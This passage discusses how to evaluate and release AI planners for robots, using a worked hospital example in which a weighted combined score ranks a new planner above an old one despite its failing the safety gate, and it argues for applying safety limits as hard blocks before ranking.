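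In October 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them. Japan proposed considering whether separate requirements are needed for systems in which one AI model does everything from perception to decision, because their behaviour can be hard to reproduce and their failures hard to trace.

### The case for a single score

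A team with ten candidate versions has to rank them, and a single combined score makes that simple. It also makes the trade-offs explicit. If managers look at four separate results, each may weigh them differently, and a manager who favours one version can stress whichever result suits it. Publishing the weights in advance prevents this and lets outsiders challenge them.

The hospital case shows what can go wrong. Suppose the company scores forecasts as 100 minus the error in centimetres and combines them with success and gate passage as follows:

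score = 0.3 × forecasts + 0.4 × success rate + 0.3 × gate passage.

| Planner | Forecasts | Success rate | Gate passage | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20 | 82 | 98 | 68.2 |
| New | 40 | 83 | 95 | 73.7 |

The new planner scores 5.5 points higher than the old one, although it fails the release gate and has no proven task benefit. Its better forecasts add 6 points. If the company drops forecasts from the formula and keeps the other weights, the old planner leads by 0.5 points.

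The weights are explicit, but they let a one-centimetre reduction in forecast error offset one more rejected proposal in every hundred, which is a strange trade-off. One could defend combined scores by arguing that only this formula is bad, and that multiplying by the safety terms, as some driving benchmarks do, avoids the worst trade-offs.

With a better formula, the evidence would still be uncertain. To include contacts with people, the company would have to enter a rate based on 200 runs without one. If it entered zero, it would be treating a short trial as proof of safety, and if it entered 1.5%, it would be treating the upper limit as the actual rate. Favarò and colleagues say that risks from many different sources in a complex system can't currently be combined into a fully quantitative total.

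*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026), which is about AI agents in general, keeps a combined score but adds "hard blocks", such as a critical safety failure, that prevent release whatever the average. A robotics team can do the same by applying every safety limit first and using the score only to rank the versions that pass. In the hospital case, only the old planner could still qualify, so the company would have nothing to rank.
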